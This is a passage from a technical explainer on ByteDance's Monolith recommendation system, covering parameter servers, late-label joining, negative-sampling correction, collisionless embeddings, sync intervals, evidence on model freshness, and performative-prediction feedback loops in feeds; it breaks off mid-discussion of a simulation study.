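Monolith's embeddings and network weights are too large for a single machine, so the system stores them on parameter servers. Training workers calculate how these parameters should change, and model servers use them to rank items for users. The system keeps one copy of the parameters on training parameter servers, where it changes constantly, and another on serving parameter servers, which supply the model servers.

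Suppose a short-video feed runs on this system and shows a user a baking lesson.

1. The model server fetches the embeddings for this user and the candidate videos from the serving parameter servers, calculates its predictions and returns a ranked list. The features it used go into a queue.
2. The user likes the lesson, and the app's log of her action goes into a second queue.
3. A program called the joiner matches the like to the stored features and writes the pair to a third queue as a training example.
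4. A training worker reads the example, fetches the current embeddings from the training parameter servers and calculates the loss. It sends back the resulting adjustments, called gradients, and the servers apply them.
5. Within minutes, the training servers copy the changed embeddings to the serving servers. The next ranking uses the new numbers.

The queues run on Kafka, open-source software that stores a stream of messages and lets other programs read them at their own pace. The joiner runs on Flink, an open-source tool that processes such streams continuously.

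Fetching parameters has to be fast because the user is waiting. *Deploying RDMA for Distributed Inference and Training at Scale* (Huang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) measured this step in a similar ByteDance system that serves recommendations in the news app Toutiao. With 300 parameter servers and 124 ranking machines, an average fetch in the busy evening hour took about 13 milliseconds with ordinary networking software and about 8 with ByteDance's replacement.

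### Matching late reactions

Actions and features can reach the joiner in any order, so Monolith gives each request a unique key and the joiner pairs records with matching keys. Some actions arrive very late. A shopper may buy a mixer days after seeing it, and the joiner cannot hold everyone's features in memory for that long, so it moves features that have waited beyond a certain time to disk. When an action arrives, the joiner checks its memory first and then the disk.

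Keeping the original features also prevents a subtle error. If the joiner looked up the shopper's features on the day of the purchase, they might include her searches for mixers since seeing the item. The model would then learn from information that it won't have when it makes a prediction.

When a user doesn't tap like on a video, the system receives no signal, so it has to wait before recording the label as 0. Liu and colleagues do not say how long it waits. If the wait were ten minutes, a missing like would not affect the model's predictions until more than ten minutes later, even with a sync interval of one minute. The sync interval is therefore only part of the delay between a reaction and a new prediction.

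In principle, the joiner could also attach a label such as "opened the app the next day", so that the model would train on retention directly. The paper does not mention such a label.

### Discarding most of the negatives

Most users do not like most videos, so negative examples can outnumber positive ones by orders of magnitude. After the join, Monolith discards some of the negatives to stop them from overwhelming the positives. This negative sampling makes positive reactions look more common than they are.

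Suppose 10,000 views of a video produce 100 likes, a true rate of 1%. If the system keeps all 100 likes but only a tenth of the 9,900 other views, the model trains on 100 likes and 990 non-likes and learns a rate of 100/1,090, or about 9.2%.

Monolith corrects the prediction when it serves users. The correction uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of a like divided by the probability of no like. If the system keeps a share r of the negatives, the learned odds are too high by a factor of 1/r, so the remedy is to add ln r:

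corrected log-odds = learned log-odds + ln r

In the example, the learned log-odds are ln(100/990), or about −2.29. With r at 0.1, ln r is about −2.30. The sum is −4.60, which corresponds to a probability of 1%.

This correction matters because TikTok's leaked formula adds likes to watch time and other reactions. Without it, a 5% chance of a like would enter the formula as 34%, and a 20% chance as 71%, so likes would add far more to a video's score than intended, much as if someone had raised V(like). If a feed ranked videos only by the chance of a like, the correction would not change their order, because it adds the same number to every log-odds.

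### A separate embedding for each ID

Recommenders commonly store embeddings in a table with a fixed number of rows. New users and videos keep arriving, so engineers use a hash function to turn any ID into a row number. Sometimes two IDs collide, meaning they get the same row and share an embedding.

Suppose a baking fan and a football fan share a row. Training moves the row's numbers towards baking each time the first finishes a baking lesson and towards football each time the second watches a match. Other features, such as the clips each has just watched, still distinguish the two users, but the numbers stored under their IDs are a blend of both. If one of them uses the app far more, the blend will mostly describe that person.

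Liu and colleagues tested the effect of collisions on MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. They hashed about 162,500 user IDs into a smaller space, leaving about 150,000 distinct IDs, so roughly 15% of users shared an embedding with another user. The model with collisions had a lower AUC than the one without.

They also compared Monolith's table with a more complex shortcut on one of ByteDance's production models, which had 2⁴⁸ possible IDs, or about 281 trillion. The shortcut divided each ID by 2²⁴, looked up one embedding for the quotient and another for the remainder, and added the two. This needs only 33.5 million rows and gives every ID its own pair of embeddings. But up to 16.8 million possible IDs share each row, so one user's reaction can still change the embeddings of unrelated users. The collisionless table performed better in this test too.

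Monolith avoids collisions through cuckoo hashing. It keeps two tables, each with its own hash function, and every ID has one possible place in each. To add ID A, Monolith tries A's place in the first table. If B is already there, A takes the place and B moves to its own place in the second table. If C occupies that place, C moves to its place in the first table, and so on until every ID has a place. If the moves repeat in a loop, Monolith rebuilds the tables with new hash functions. Looking up an ID takes at most two checks, however large the tables become.

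If Monolith kept a table row for every ID, it would soon run out of memory. Popular IDs may occur millions of times, but unpopular ones may occur fewer than ten times, which is too few for the model to learn a useful embedding. Monolith therefore admits an ID only after it has occurred a minimum number of times, and it uses a probabilistic filter to exclude some of the remaining IDs. Monolith also deletes IDs that have been inactive for a set period, such as those of departed users and old videos. Engineers can set a different period for each table.

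These filters limit how much fast updates can help new videos. If the minimum were ten occurrences, a video that only five people had seen would have no embedding of its own to update, and the model would have to rely on features such as its creator and sound.

### The switch from stored to live data

ByteDance's engineers use batch training when they change a model's architecture. The training workers go through the stored examples only once, unlike in much of deep learning. After the model is deployed, the workers switch to online training and take new examples straight from the queue.

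Both stages use examples from the same joiner. A separate job copies them from the queue to HDFS, a file system that spreads data over many machines, so the company has past examples ready for the next new model. The live and archived examples therefore have the same form.

ByteDance has since combined the two stages. *Primus* (Shan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that trains a model on stored and live data together and controls which examples take priority, so that old data does not hold back new updates. Applying this method to four models raised advertising revenue by 0.4% to 2.4%. These gains came from the whole method, so they don't measure the effect of fresher parameters alone.

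### Minutes for embeddings, a day for the network

ByteDance's production models usually take up several terabytes. Copying an entire model every few minutes to the servers that answer users would strain the network. Those servers cannot stop answering users during the transfer, so they would need twice the memory to receive the new version while still using the old one.

Monolith avoids this by sending only the embeddings that have changed since the last transfer. It keeps a list of their IDs, the "touched keys". Liu and colleagues describe the sync interval as "minute-level" without giving an exact number.

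"Monolith: Real Time Recommendation System With Collisionless Embedding Table" estimates the traffic by supposing that training changes 100,000 embeddings in a minute. Each embedding contains 1,024 four-byte numbers, or about 4 KB, so the transfer is about 400 MB a minute, one ten-thousandth the size of a 4-terabyte model.

A busy video app would probably touch more embeddings than this. If 15 million people each spent an hour a day in an app, an average of about 625,000 would be watching at once, and their user embeddings alone would come to 2.5 GB a minute. Still, a 25-gigabit-per-second network connection, like those in the clusters Huang and colleagues measured, could in principle carry a minute's worth in about a second.

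Monolith copies dense parameters to the model that serves users only once a day, preferably when traffic is lowest, such as at midnight. Every training example affects these parameters, but a few minutes of new examples hardly change them because the total volume of data is enormous. An embedding can change much faster because it depends only on the few examples that involve its own ID. The serving model therefore combines embeddings that are minutes old with dense parameters that may be a day old. Liu and colleagues saw no conspicuous loss from this mismatch.

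Monolith's updates within minutes change what the model has stored about particular users, videos and other IDs. After thousands of people finish a new baking lesson, the video's updated embedding can change the predictions for everyone else who might see it. But if users in general start to tire of a third prank clip in a row, that pattern probably depends partly on the dense weights, so the serving model may not fully reflect it until the next daily copy of those weights.

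The app adds its own delay. TikTok's servers send the phone a manifest file listing recommended videos, which the user goes through in order, according to *SILC* (2026), a paper on video delivery. New parameters can affect only lists that the servers have not yet made. This may help explain why *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025), a study of TikTok users, found that recommendations did not reflect the actions a user had just performed.

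### Losing a day of training

When a training parameter server fails, it loses the parameter changes made since its last snapshot, a full copy of the parameters kept for recovery. Liu and colleagues were surprised to find that they could take snapshots once a day with almost no loss of accuracy, because they had expected minute-level updates to require more frequent ones.

They explain this with a short calculation. Suppose the parameters are spread over 1,000 servers and each has a 0.01% chance of failing on a given day. One server will then fail about every ten days. If the embeddings of 15 million daily users are spread evenly, each server holds those of 15,000 users. When a server fails, the model therefore loses up to a day of feedback from 0.1% of users, or 0.01% a day on average. The dense weights on the failed server change so slowly that losing a day's updates hardly matters.

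The calculation leaves out the videos. A server that holds a thousandth of the users' embeddings may also hold a thousandth of the videos' embeddings, and losing a day of updates would erase all the training for a clip posted that morning. Fresh updates also still matter in general. When Liu and colleagues varied the sync interval, shorter intervals gave more accurate predictions. A longer interval makes all recently changed embeddings stale at once, whereas a failure makes only a thousandth of the parameters stale.

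### Whether the For You feed runs on Monolith

Articles about TikTok often mention Monolith, but Liu and colleagues do not say that the For You feed runs on it. The only product they name is BytePlus Recommend, through which ByteDance sells recommendation technology to other companies. They mention short-video ranking as a task that needs fast feedback, but their live comparison of online and batch training used an advertising model.

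The code that ByteDance released doesn't settle the matter. Liu and colleagues introduce it as a general framework for recommendation built on Google's TensorFlow software, without naming TikTok or Douyin. In late 2024, Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, listed the code's last change as November 2023, so the public version may be well behind the one ByteDance uses.

The Next Platform, a trade publication, described Monolith's use in TikTok as unconfirmed but quoted ByteDance's statement that the system "has been deployed on some of the most important products in ByteDance". TikTok and Douyin are obvious candidates, though the company's advertising systems would also fit that description.

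Two talks by ByteDance engineers indirectly link Monolith to Douyin. Xu (2023), in *ByteDance Primus*, listed Monolith, TensorFlow and PyTorch as training frameworks that Primus helps to run. Mao (2023), in *Bytedance deep learning batch flow integrated training practice*, presented Primus as part of the company's work on combining stored and live data. According to the speaker's biography, the resulting training engine supports Douyin's video recommendations. Neither source specifies which framework Douyin's models used, so the evidence at best suggests a link.

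There is firmer evidence that Douyin trains on live data, whatever the software is called. *Real-time Indexing for Large-scale Recommendation by Streaming Vector Quantization Retriever* explains how the app cuts about a billion videos down to a shortlist. The system sorts videos into some 16,000 clusters and searches those that best match the user. Older methods took one to two hours to rebuild their index, which stayed fixed in the meantime. The new system assigns videos to clusters as it trains on the stream of users' reactions, and it stores the assignments on a parameter server. A second stream passes every candidate video through the model without labels, so unpopular videos also get up-to-date assignments.

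A new version of this model goes into service every 5 to 10 minutes. By January 2025, the design had replaced all the major retrieval models in Douyin and its lighter version, Douyin Lite. Douyin's claim that its system updates at "minute level" is therefore true of model parameters in at least the retrieval stage. The paper does not name Monolith or give an update interval for the ranking model.

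Huang and colleagues list TikTok among the services that share Monolith's general architecture, in which workers fetch parameters from many servers and trainers send updates back. But many companies use this design, and their paper does not cite Monolith. The training job they measured was offline, so it does not show how often TikTok's serving model receives new parameters.

ByteDance may also have replaced Monolith. The training framework in *LONGER*, a 2025 paper on advertising and shopping models, accepts both stored and streaming data but has no separate parameter servers. It keeps the embeddings and dense weights together on GPU machines and updates them at the same time. If TikTok adopted this framework, its feed model could still train online, but Monolith's split between minute-level and daily updates might no longer apply.

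A 2026 TikTok job notice for the team that builds the For You feed's training and serving systems lists experience with PyTorch, TensorFlow or other frameworks but doesn't mention Monolith. The omission is weak evidence of whether the team uses Monolith, since few outside applicants would have used ByteDance's own software.

*KuaiFormer* (2024) describes a shortlisting model at ByteDance's rival Kuaishou that also trains continuously and sends new parameters to the live service at intervals of minutes. If TikTok has an advantage over such competitors, a short sync interval alone is unlikely to explain it.

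## What faster model updates gain in accuracy

ByteDance's published evidence for short sync intervals comes from two experiments by Liu and colleagues. One replayed old advertising data, and the other ran an advertising model on live traffic. Both measured AUC, and neither involved a video feed.

### Replaying two days of clicks

The first experiment used a public dataset from the advertising company Criteo. It covers seven days of ads in time order and records whether users clicked on them. Liu and colleagues trained a standard click-prediction model on the first five days, then treated the last two as if they were arriving live. They cut those two days into consecutive pieces and repeated three steps:

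1. Copy the training model's parameters to the serving model.
2. Measure the serving model's AUC on the next piece, which neither model has seen.
3. Train the training model on that piece.

The serving model received new parameters about every five hours with 10 pieces, every hour with 50, and every half hour with 100. The baseline was a batch model that stopped training after the first five days.

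| Sync interval | AUC, online training | AUC, batch training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 79.66% | 79.42% | 0.24 points |
| 1 hour | 79.78% | 79.44% | 0.34 points |
| 30 minutes | 79.80% | 79.43% | 0.37 points |

Given 10,000 pairs of ads, each with one that drew a click and one that did not, the batch model would score the clicked ad higher in 7,943 pairs, and the model with half-hourly updates would in 7,980. Cutting the update interval from five hours to one gains 12 pairs, but cutting it from one hour to 30 minutes gains only 2, or 0.02 percentage points. Liu and colleagues give margins of 0.005 points for the one-hour average and 0.008 for the 30-minute average, so the exact size of that last gain is uncertain.

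Online and batch training differ in accuracy because the online model learns from newer data and from more of it, nearly seven days' worth by the end instead of five. Comparing sync intervals better isolates the effect of update speed, because those models train on the same examples in the same order and differ only in how soon the serving model receives the results.

Liu and colleagues concluded that the interval should be as short as possible, and ByteDance copies embeddings at intervals of minutes. But the shortest interval tested in this experiment was 30 minutes. The simulation also copied every parameter each time, while the production system copies dense weights only once a day.

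In *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested model updates on five billion examples from ByteDance. Over an hour, a model that received no updates had an AUC 1.29% lower than one updated every ten minutes. On the Criteo data the gap was 2.24%, several times what Liu and colleagues found over two days. One possible reason is that Yu and colleagues started from a model saved on the first day, which may have had more to learn from any additional data, however recent.

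### A live test with an unclear baseline

In the second Monolith experiment, Liu and colleagues compared online and batch training for seven days on one of ByteDance's advertising models. Online training improved AUC by 16% on average, with daily gains of 14.0% to 18.1%. The largest improvement on the Criteo data was less than 0.5%.

The live figures are hard to interpret because Liu and colleagues do not give the AUC of either model. If the batch model scored 65%, a relative improvement of 16% would bring it to about 75%, while an improvement of 16 percentage points would bring it to 81%. Some engineers calculate relative improvement only on the part of AUC above the 50% that guessing achieves, which would make the new score about 67%.

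The paper also doesn't report how often the batch model was retrained. If that model was weeks old, it had no embeddings for ads launched after its last training, and a daily update might have captured most of the gain. The test compared online training with batch training, so it doesn't show whether updating every minute is better than updating every hour. The paper reports no results from the test for watch time, retention or users' welfare.

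### Why each cut in delay gains less

A simple model shows why the benefit shrinks. Suppose a number measures how much a user likes baking videos, and it follows a random walk, changing every hour by a random amount with mean zero and variance s. The recommender receives the exact value at each refresh and uses it until the next one.

After t hours, the expected squared error is s × t. Averaging this over a sync interval of T hours gives:

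mean squared error = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ s·t dt = sT/2

The error is 12s with daily updates, 0.5s with hourly updates and 0.008s with updates every minute. Moving from daily to hourly updates removes 96% of the error, and moving from hourly to every minute removes most of the remaining 4%.

The formula roughly matches the Criteo results at short intervals. Shortening the interval from five hours to one should reduce the error by 2s, and shortening it from one hour to 30 minutes should reduce it by 0.25s, a ratio of eight to one. The AUC gains were 0.12 and 0.02 points, a ratio of six to one. If AUC kept improving in proportion, going from 30 minutes to one minute would add about another 0.02 points. This is a rough guess, since AUC does not measure squared error.

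Over longer periods, the formula overestimates the loss of accuracy. The batch model was 24 hours old on average during the two simulated days. At the same rate, its AUC should have been about 1.3 points below that of the model with five-hour updates, but the actual gap was 0.24. Real tastes probably don't keep drifting further from where they began. Someone who loses interest in baking for a day may return to it, making the old estimate accurate again.

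The formula also assumes that each refresh reveals the user's exact taste. In practice, the model learns only from reactions, and copying parameters more often does not produce more reactions. If a user last opened the app yesterday evening, her embedding will be the same when she returns tonight, whether the system updates every minute or every hour. The shorter interval affects her embedding mainly while she is watching, when the model also has another way to adapt.

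### New inputs and new parameters

A model can change its predictions because its inputs change or because its parameters do. Suppose a model predicts whether a user will finish a dog video, using only n, the number of dog videos among the last ten videos she finished:

log-odds of finishing = −1 + 0.5n

If n is 0, the predicted chance is 27%. After she has finished three dog videos, it is 62%. The parameters, −1 and 0.5, have not changed. The model learned them earlier from many users, and those who had finished several dog videos usually finished another. The app only has to supply the new value of n to shift the feed towards dogs within a session.

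The model needs training when the relationship itself changes. If users start getting tired of dogs after two videos, 0.5 is too high, and supplying a newer n will not correct it. The model also needs training to learn an embedding for a new video.

*TransAct* (2023) describes how a ranking model at Pinterest, an image-sharing service, reads a user's latest 100 actions. In a live test, Pinterest compared a version trained on two weeks of stored data with a model that lacked this input. With the input, users saved 11% more images, hid 10% fewer and spent 2% more time on the service. Saves rose by 17% among people who had not saved anything in the previous 28 days.

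When Pinterest's engineers left the model unchanged, its advantage shrank over two weeks. Retraining it on new data raised engagement again, and Pinterest found that retraining twice a week was enough to keep engagement steady. So the feed could respond to a user's latest action even when the model's parameters were several days old.

The new input also reduced the number of broad subjects each user saw by 2% to 3%, which the engineers attributed to the model's focus on short-term interests. They reduced the drop to about 1% by hiding a random stretch of recent actions, up to 24 hours long, during training. A feed can therefore become more repetitive even when training is no faster. A successor, *TransAct V2* (2025), combines recent actions with the user's much longer history.

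Other companies also combine recent inputs with slower training. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026) reports that LinkedIn updates its feed models daily, and that early live tests of such updates on a new model brought further gains. *Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking* (2026) measures the two kinds of delay separately in search advertising. Using a six-month-old model reduced its gain by 3.40 points, much more than using a slightly outdated summary of the user's history did. But six months is a very long delay, so this result is not evidence for updating every minute.

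In the drift formula, s is the drift that new parameters still have to correct. Inputs that track a user's changing interests reduce s, so a feed that makes better use of recent actions as inputs should gain less from rapid training on those actions.

### Live tests of update delay

Few published experiments change only the update delay and report engagement. Tencent, the Chinese company that owns WeChat, ran one on a short-video service. *Ekko* (Sima, Fu and colleagues, 2022) describes the system it used, which spreads new parameters across Tencent's data centres in 2.4 seconds.

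For 15 days they ran two copies of the service's ranking model, each on 1% of the traffic. The control group's model received its training data 20 minutes late. The test therefore concerned new parameters rather than new inputs. Compared with the control group, users of the faster model:

- spent 1.68% more time browsing videos, or about one extra minute for someone who watches for an hour
- were 2.17% more likely to click on comments
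- saw a 3.82% higher proportion of videos posted within the past hour.

This is the best evidence that faster updates can increase engagement with short videos. The effect is surprisingly large, given how little AUC improved on the Criteo data when the update interval fell from one hour to 30 minutes. It exceeds the 1.08% increase in time spent that Douyin obtained from its much larger RankMixer model, although the apps and tests differ too much for a close comparison.

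New videos may explain some of the difference. The drift formula describes an estimate that gradually becomes outdated, but a model with a 20-minute delay has not yet trained on any viewers' reactions to a video posted ten minutes ago. Sima and colleagues do not show that new videos caused the extra viewing, and they do not report margins of error or any effect on retention. Because they compared updates within seconds with a 20-minute delay, their result does not show how much of the benefit a five-minute interval would capture.

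ByteDance's closest evidence from live tests comes from the models that shortlist videos for Douyin. *Real-time Indexing for Large-scale Recommendation by Streaming Vector Quantization Retriever* reports tests in which the company replaced an older index with one that it refreshes every 5 to 10 minutes. Watch time on Douyin and Douyin Lite rose by 0.03% to 0.13%, or at most five seconds per hour watched. Active days rose by about 0.01% in most of the tests. Each test changed at most four of the platform's hundreds of shortlisting models, so a small effect is unsurprising. The new index also distributed popular videos more evenly among its clusters and learned the clusters directly from users' reactions, so the tests cannot establish how much of the gain came from faster updates.

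Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has also moved toward faster updates. *QuickUpdate* (Matam, Ramezani and colleagues, 2024) found that delaying updates to one of Meta's large models by seven hours reduced accuracy by more than 0.6% compared with a fully fresh model. Since 2021, Meta has cut its usual delay from 3–6 hours to about one minute, according to its *Model Freshness Systems at Scale* (2025). Its engineers say fresher models can significantly improve engagement, but they publish no figures. They also say some models work well with hourly updates.

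Sima and colleagues warn that faster updates can also make recommendations worse, because updates based on a few seconds or minutes of data contain noise. Their system monitors the models in service and can undo the last minute of changes in 6.4 seconds. Meta lets its teams choose between checking an update for tens of minutes and sending it out almost immediately, with tools to reverse it if something goes wrong.

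Data transfers can also become a problem. In one of Yu and colleagues' tests, with 50 terabytes of embeddings, sending all the changes every five minutes required more than 60 minutes of transfer time per hour. A company in that position would have to send only some of the changes, buy more network capacity or send updates less often.

### New videos, new users and sudden trends

A new reaction improves the model's estimate more when the model has less data. Suppose 60% of viewers will finish a video, and the system estimates this rate from the views so far. The typical error is about 15 percentage points after 10 views, 5 after 100, and 0.5 after 10,000. Another 100 views would therefore greatly improve the estimate for a video with 10 views but barely change it for one with 10,000.

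This fits what Meta's engineers found. In the later stages of ranking, embeddings of individual items can benefit substantially from immediate updates. Updates to dense parameters can be delayed by tens of minutes without harming performance.

New videos can also benefit from fresh inputs. *PinEqualizer* (2026) describes how Pinterest counts reactions to new content in near real time and gives the counts to its models, which can then respond faster than with daily counts. Pinterest keeps the slower counts for older content to save money. If the model has already learned that a high early save rate is a good sign, it can promote a new image without being retrained.

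New users present a similar problem because the system has little history for them. Sima and colleagues add that privacy laws have increased the number of anonymous users, and a service may have to learn about these users again when they return. Here too, inputs can help first. Monolith filters out rare IDs, so a new user's first few reactions may influence the feed only through inputs and the parameters shared with other users.

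Faster updates help a model catch short-lived trends. If a trend lasts three hours, a model with daily updates will probably miss it. A model with hourly updates misses the first 30 minutes on average, and one that updates every minute misses about 30 seconds. Meta's engineers give the example of a football match, where fans would rather see posts about a dramatic moment straight away than hours later.

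Live shopping changes just as fast, since a seller may switch from shoes to kettles mid-broadcast. *TAGR* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Kuaishou handles this in advertising. Kuaishou's system represents each live ad by a short code based on the current scene and products, and recalculates the code every minute. Replacing fixed codes with regularly updated ones raised revenue by 1.7%. The full system raised revenue by 16.1% overall and by 18.4% for newly started streams, but it included many other changes, such as giving more weight to valuable ads during training.

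However fast the updates, a model cannot learn how viewers react to a video that nobody has seen. YouTube has therefore combined rapid learning with deliberate exploration, in a system that Yi, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023), in *Online Matching*, describe. The system groups users with similar interests and estimates how well each new video will do with each group. It then ranks the videos by the following score:

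score = estimated reward + α × uncertainty

The uncertainty is high for a video with few views and falls as reactions come in. α sets how strongly the system favours videos with uncertain estimates. Suppose α is 1, a familiar video has an estimated reward of 0.50 and an uncertainty of 0.02, and a new one has 0.40 and 0.20. The new video scores 0.60 and the familiar one 0.52, so the new one ranks first. If its estimated reward is still 0.40 once its uncertainty has fallen to 0.05, its score drops to 0.45 and the familiar video ranks first again.

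In live tests, the system helped YouTube discover good new videos. Yi and colleagues point out that Monolith and similar real-time systems lack this kind of explicit exploration strategy. Without one, faster updates may only help a recommender settle sooner on the videos it already shows.

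## What repeated retraining converges to

Most accuracy tests of faster updates treat users' behaviour as something the model must track. On a live feed, the model also influences that behaviour by selecting what people see, and its next version trains on what they do in response. Faster updates repeat this cycle more often. Whether that gives a recommender more power over its users depends on what the repeated retraining converges to.

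Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues worked out the basic mathematics in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome. For example, when a bank judges that a borrower is likely to default, it charges her more interest, which makes default more likely. A prediction can also undermine itself. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a driving route predicted to be the fastest, which may clog up once enough drivers take it.

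### Stable and optimal models

Textbook machine learning assumes that the data come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with D(θ), the distribution that arises when the company deploys a model with parameters θ. Retraining then follows a rule that they call repeated risk minimisation:

θₜ₊₁ = the parameters with the lowest expected loss on data from D(θₜ)

The company deploys a model, collects the resulting data, finds the model that fits them best, deploys that one and starts again. If the best-fitting model is the one already deployed, retraining changes nothing, and the model is performatively stable. A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss of all models when each is tested on the data it would itself produce. To find it, the company would have to know how users respond to models it hasn't deployed.

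Whether retraining settles down depends on three quantities:

- sensitivity (ε), the most that the data can shift when the parameters change by one unit
- strong convexity (γ), the least curvature that the loss has anywhere, which determines how firmly the data pin down the best model
- smoothness (β), the fastest rate at which the slope of the loss can change as the data or parameters change.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If ε is below γ/β, this factor is below 1, and repeated retraining converges to a single stable point from any starting model.

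If users respond more strongly than that, retraining may never settle. Suppose a user finishes every prank clip as long as the model predicts less than a 50% chance that she will, because the clips are still rare in her feed. Once the prediction reaches 50%, the clips fill her feed and she finishes none. A model that fits only the latest data will alternate between predicting 100% and 0% forever. Updating it every minute would only make it alternate more often.

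Training methods that also use older data can avoid such swings. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, studied "no-regret" methods, whose average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. These include common forms of gradient descent. They proved that however users respond, the sequence of models such a method produces is stable as a mixture, meaning that no single model would have done noticeably better over all the data the sequence generated. In the prank example, a model that averages all past reactions ends up near 50%. This helps explain why ordinary training doesn't usually cause runaway feedback, but a stable mixture can still be far from the best one.

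### A user who follows the prediction

In an invented example, a model is repeatedly retrained to predict q, the chance that a user likes a baking lesson. Her actual chance of liking one is 0.2 + 0.5q, because a higher q makes the feed show such lessons more prominently, which makes her more likely to like them. The loss is the squared error, which is (1 − q)² if she likes the lesson and q² if she doesn't.

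For a fixed reaction rate p, the expected loss is p − 2pq + q², which is lowest when q = p. Retraining therefore sets q to the reaction rate that the previous q produced.

| Deployed prediction | Reaction rate it produces | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.22 |
| 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| 0.35 | 0.375 | 0.235 |
| 0.375 | 0.3875 | 0.2375 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.24 |

For squared error, β = γ = 2, so the threshold γ/β is 1. The sensitivity is 0.5, below the threshold, and the distance to the stable point starts at 0.4 and halves with each round.

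On the first round's data, changing the prediction from 0.2 to 0.3 lowers the loss from 0.22 to 0.21. But deploying the new prediction changes the user's behaviour, and the loss is then 0.23. By the time the prediction reaches 0.4, it exactly matches her behaviour, but the loss has risen at every step.

Substituting 0.2 + 0.5q for p gives a loss after deployment of 0.2 + 0.1q, so the best prediction to deploy is q = 0, with a loss of 0.20. The user then likes 20% of the lessons, so the prediction is too low, but her behaviour has become easier to predict. Retraining moves away from this point because it fits the data from the last model as if deploying the next one would not change them.

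"Best" here refers only to prediction error. If the company wanted as many likes as possible, it would deploy q = 1, which gives a reaction rate of 0.7. Retraining would undo that too, taking the prediction from 1 to 0.7, 0.55, 0.475 and eventually back to 0.4, where the prediction equals the reaction rate. Retraining more often would only get it there sooner.

Perdomo and colleagues give a similar example with a biased coin. The optimal model again makes outcomes more predictable, and it makes stronger predictions than the stable one. They also prove that the stable and optimal points lie within 2Lε/γ of each other, where L is the most the loss can change per unit change in the data. For the baking lesson, this bound is 0.5 and the actual distance is 0.4, so the two points are close only if the model's influence is weak.

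### From one video to an order of videos

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) applies the same recursion to many items at once, with predicted watch time as one example. Suppose the reaction to each video is s + bq, where q is the model's prediction, s is the part that doesn't depend on the model, such as the video's quality, and b is the strength of the model's influence. If b is below 1, the prediction settles at s/(1 − b). For the baking lesson, that is 0.2/0.5, or 0.4.

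If b is the same for every video, all the predictions grow by the same factor, so their order still reflects s. Hardt gives the example of a click that is 90% due to the display ranking and 10% due to quality, and says that retraining eventually settles on quality even then. With b at 0.9, each round removes only a tenth of the remaining error, so removing 90% of an initial error takes 22 rounds. That is about three weeks of daily retraining, or under two hours at five-minute intervals if users respond immediately.

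The order can change if exposure affects some videos more than others. If a prank clip has an s of 0.15 and a b of 0.7, its prediction settles at 0.5, above the baking lesson's 0.4, even though the user would have preferred the lesson if the model had not influenced them. Hardt's formulas allow for such differences, so the stable ranking need not follow quality. This literature contains no published measurement of b for TikTok's videos, so how often this happens on the For You feed is unknown.

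### The user's own pace

The analysis so far assumes that users respond to each new prediction at once. That is reasonable for the effect of a video's position, since people can only react to what is in front of them, but tastes probably change more slowly. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) extends the theory to populations that respond gradually. In one version of the theory, the data move a fixed fraction of the way in each round towards the distribution that the current model would eventually produce.

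Suppose the fraction is 5% a day. If the prediction stayed fixed, the user would cover half the distance in about two weeks, since 0.95 to the power of 13.5 is about 0.5. With retraining, the prediction rises as she changes, which moves her destination further away. Getting halfway from 0.2 to the stable point of 0.4 then takes:

- about 30 days with weekly retraining
- 27.4 days with daily retraining
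- 27.0 days with retraining every five minutes.

After nearly four weeks, the five-minute model is about eight hours ahead of the daily one. The lead is small because the user's tastes change slowly, and syncing the model more often doesn't speed them up. The 5% figure is invented, and if her tastes could shift within an hour, daily retraining would slow the loop considerably, but both schedules would still lead to the same stable point. In the original example, where the user responds instantly, the prediction goes from 0.2 to 0.399 in eight days with daily retraining and in 40 minutes with five-minute retraining. After those eight days, the two models are practically identical.

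Brown and colleagues also simulated a bank with three groups of loan applicants, who adapted to its model after different delays. Retraining every round reached the stable point sooner than waiting to retrain until all three groups had adapted. But unless the applicants responded very strongly, both schedules reached high accuracy long before they settled, and they differed little.

Very frequent deployment can slow convergence. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) compares deploying a model after every training example with waiting until it has learned from a batch of examples. Both approaches reach the same stable point under the convergence condition. In simulations, immediate deployment did better when the model had little influence on the data, but waiting did better when that influence was strong. Deploying after every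 example keeps shifting the data the model is being trained to fit. Monolith's schedule lies somewhere between the two, since a minute of data from a large app contains many examples.

### Learning only from what the feed shows

Hardt's result requires that data keep arriving for every video, but a feed gets reactions only to the videos it shows. If the model underestimates a video, the feed may stop showing it, and then no new data arrives to correct the estimate.

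*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) discusses a classic version of this problem. A greedy algorithm always picks the option with the highest estimate so far. Suppose a user finishes 60% of baking lessons and 40% of prank clips, and the algorithm starts by showing her one of each. There is a 16% chance (0.4 × 0.4) that she skips the lesson and finishes the prank. The estimate for baking is then 0, while the estimate for pranks will always stay above 0 because she finished one, so the algorithm never shows her baking again. Every later update, however fast, adds data only about pranks.

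Greedy choice can succeed in some problems where the result for one option also gives information about others. Ranking models share information between similar users and videos, so a real feed is less likely to exclude a subject completely after one skipped clip.

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated what happens when recommenders learn from behaviour they have already influenced. Each simulated community had 100 users with fixed tastes. In every step, ten new items appeared and each user picked one item, based on her imperfect knowledge of what she would enjoy and the item's position in the list. An item in tenth place carried about 16% of the weight it would have had in first place.

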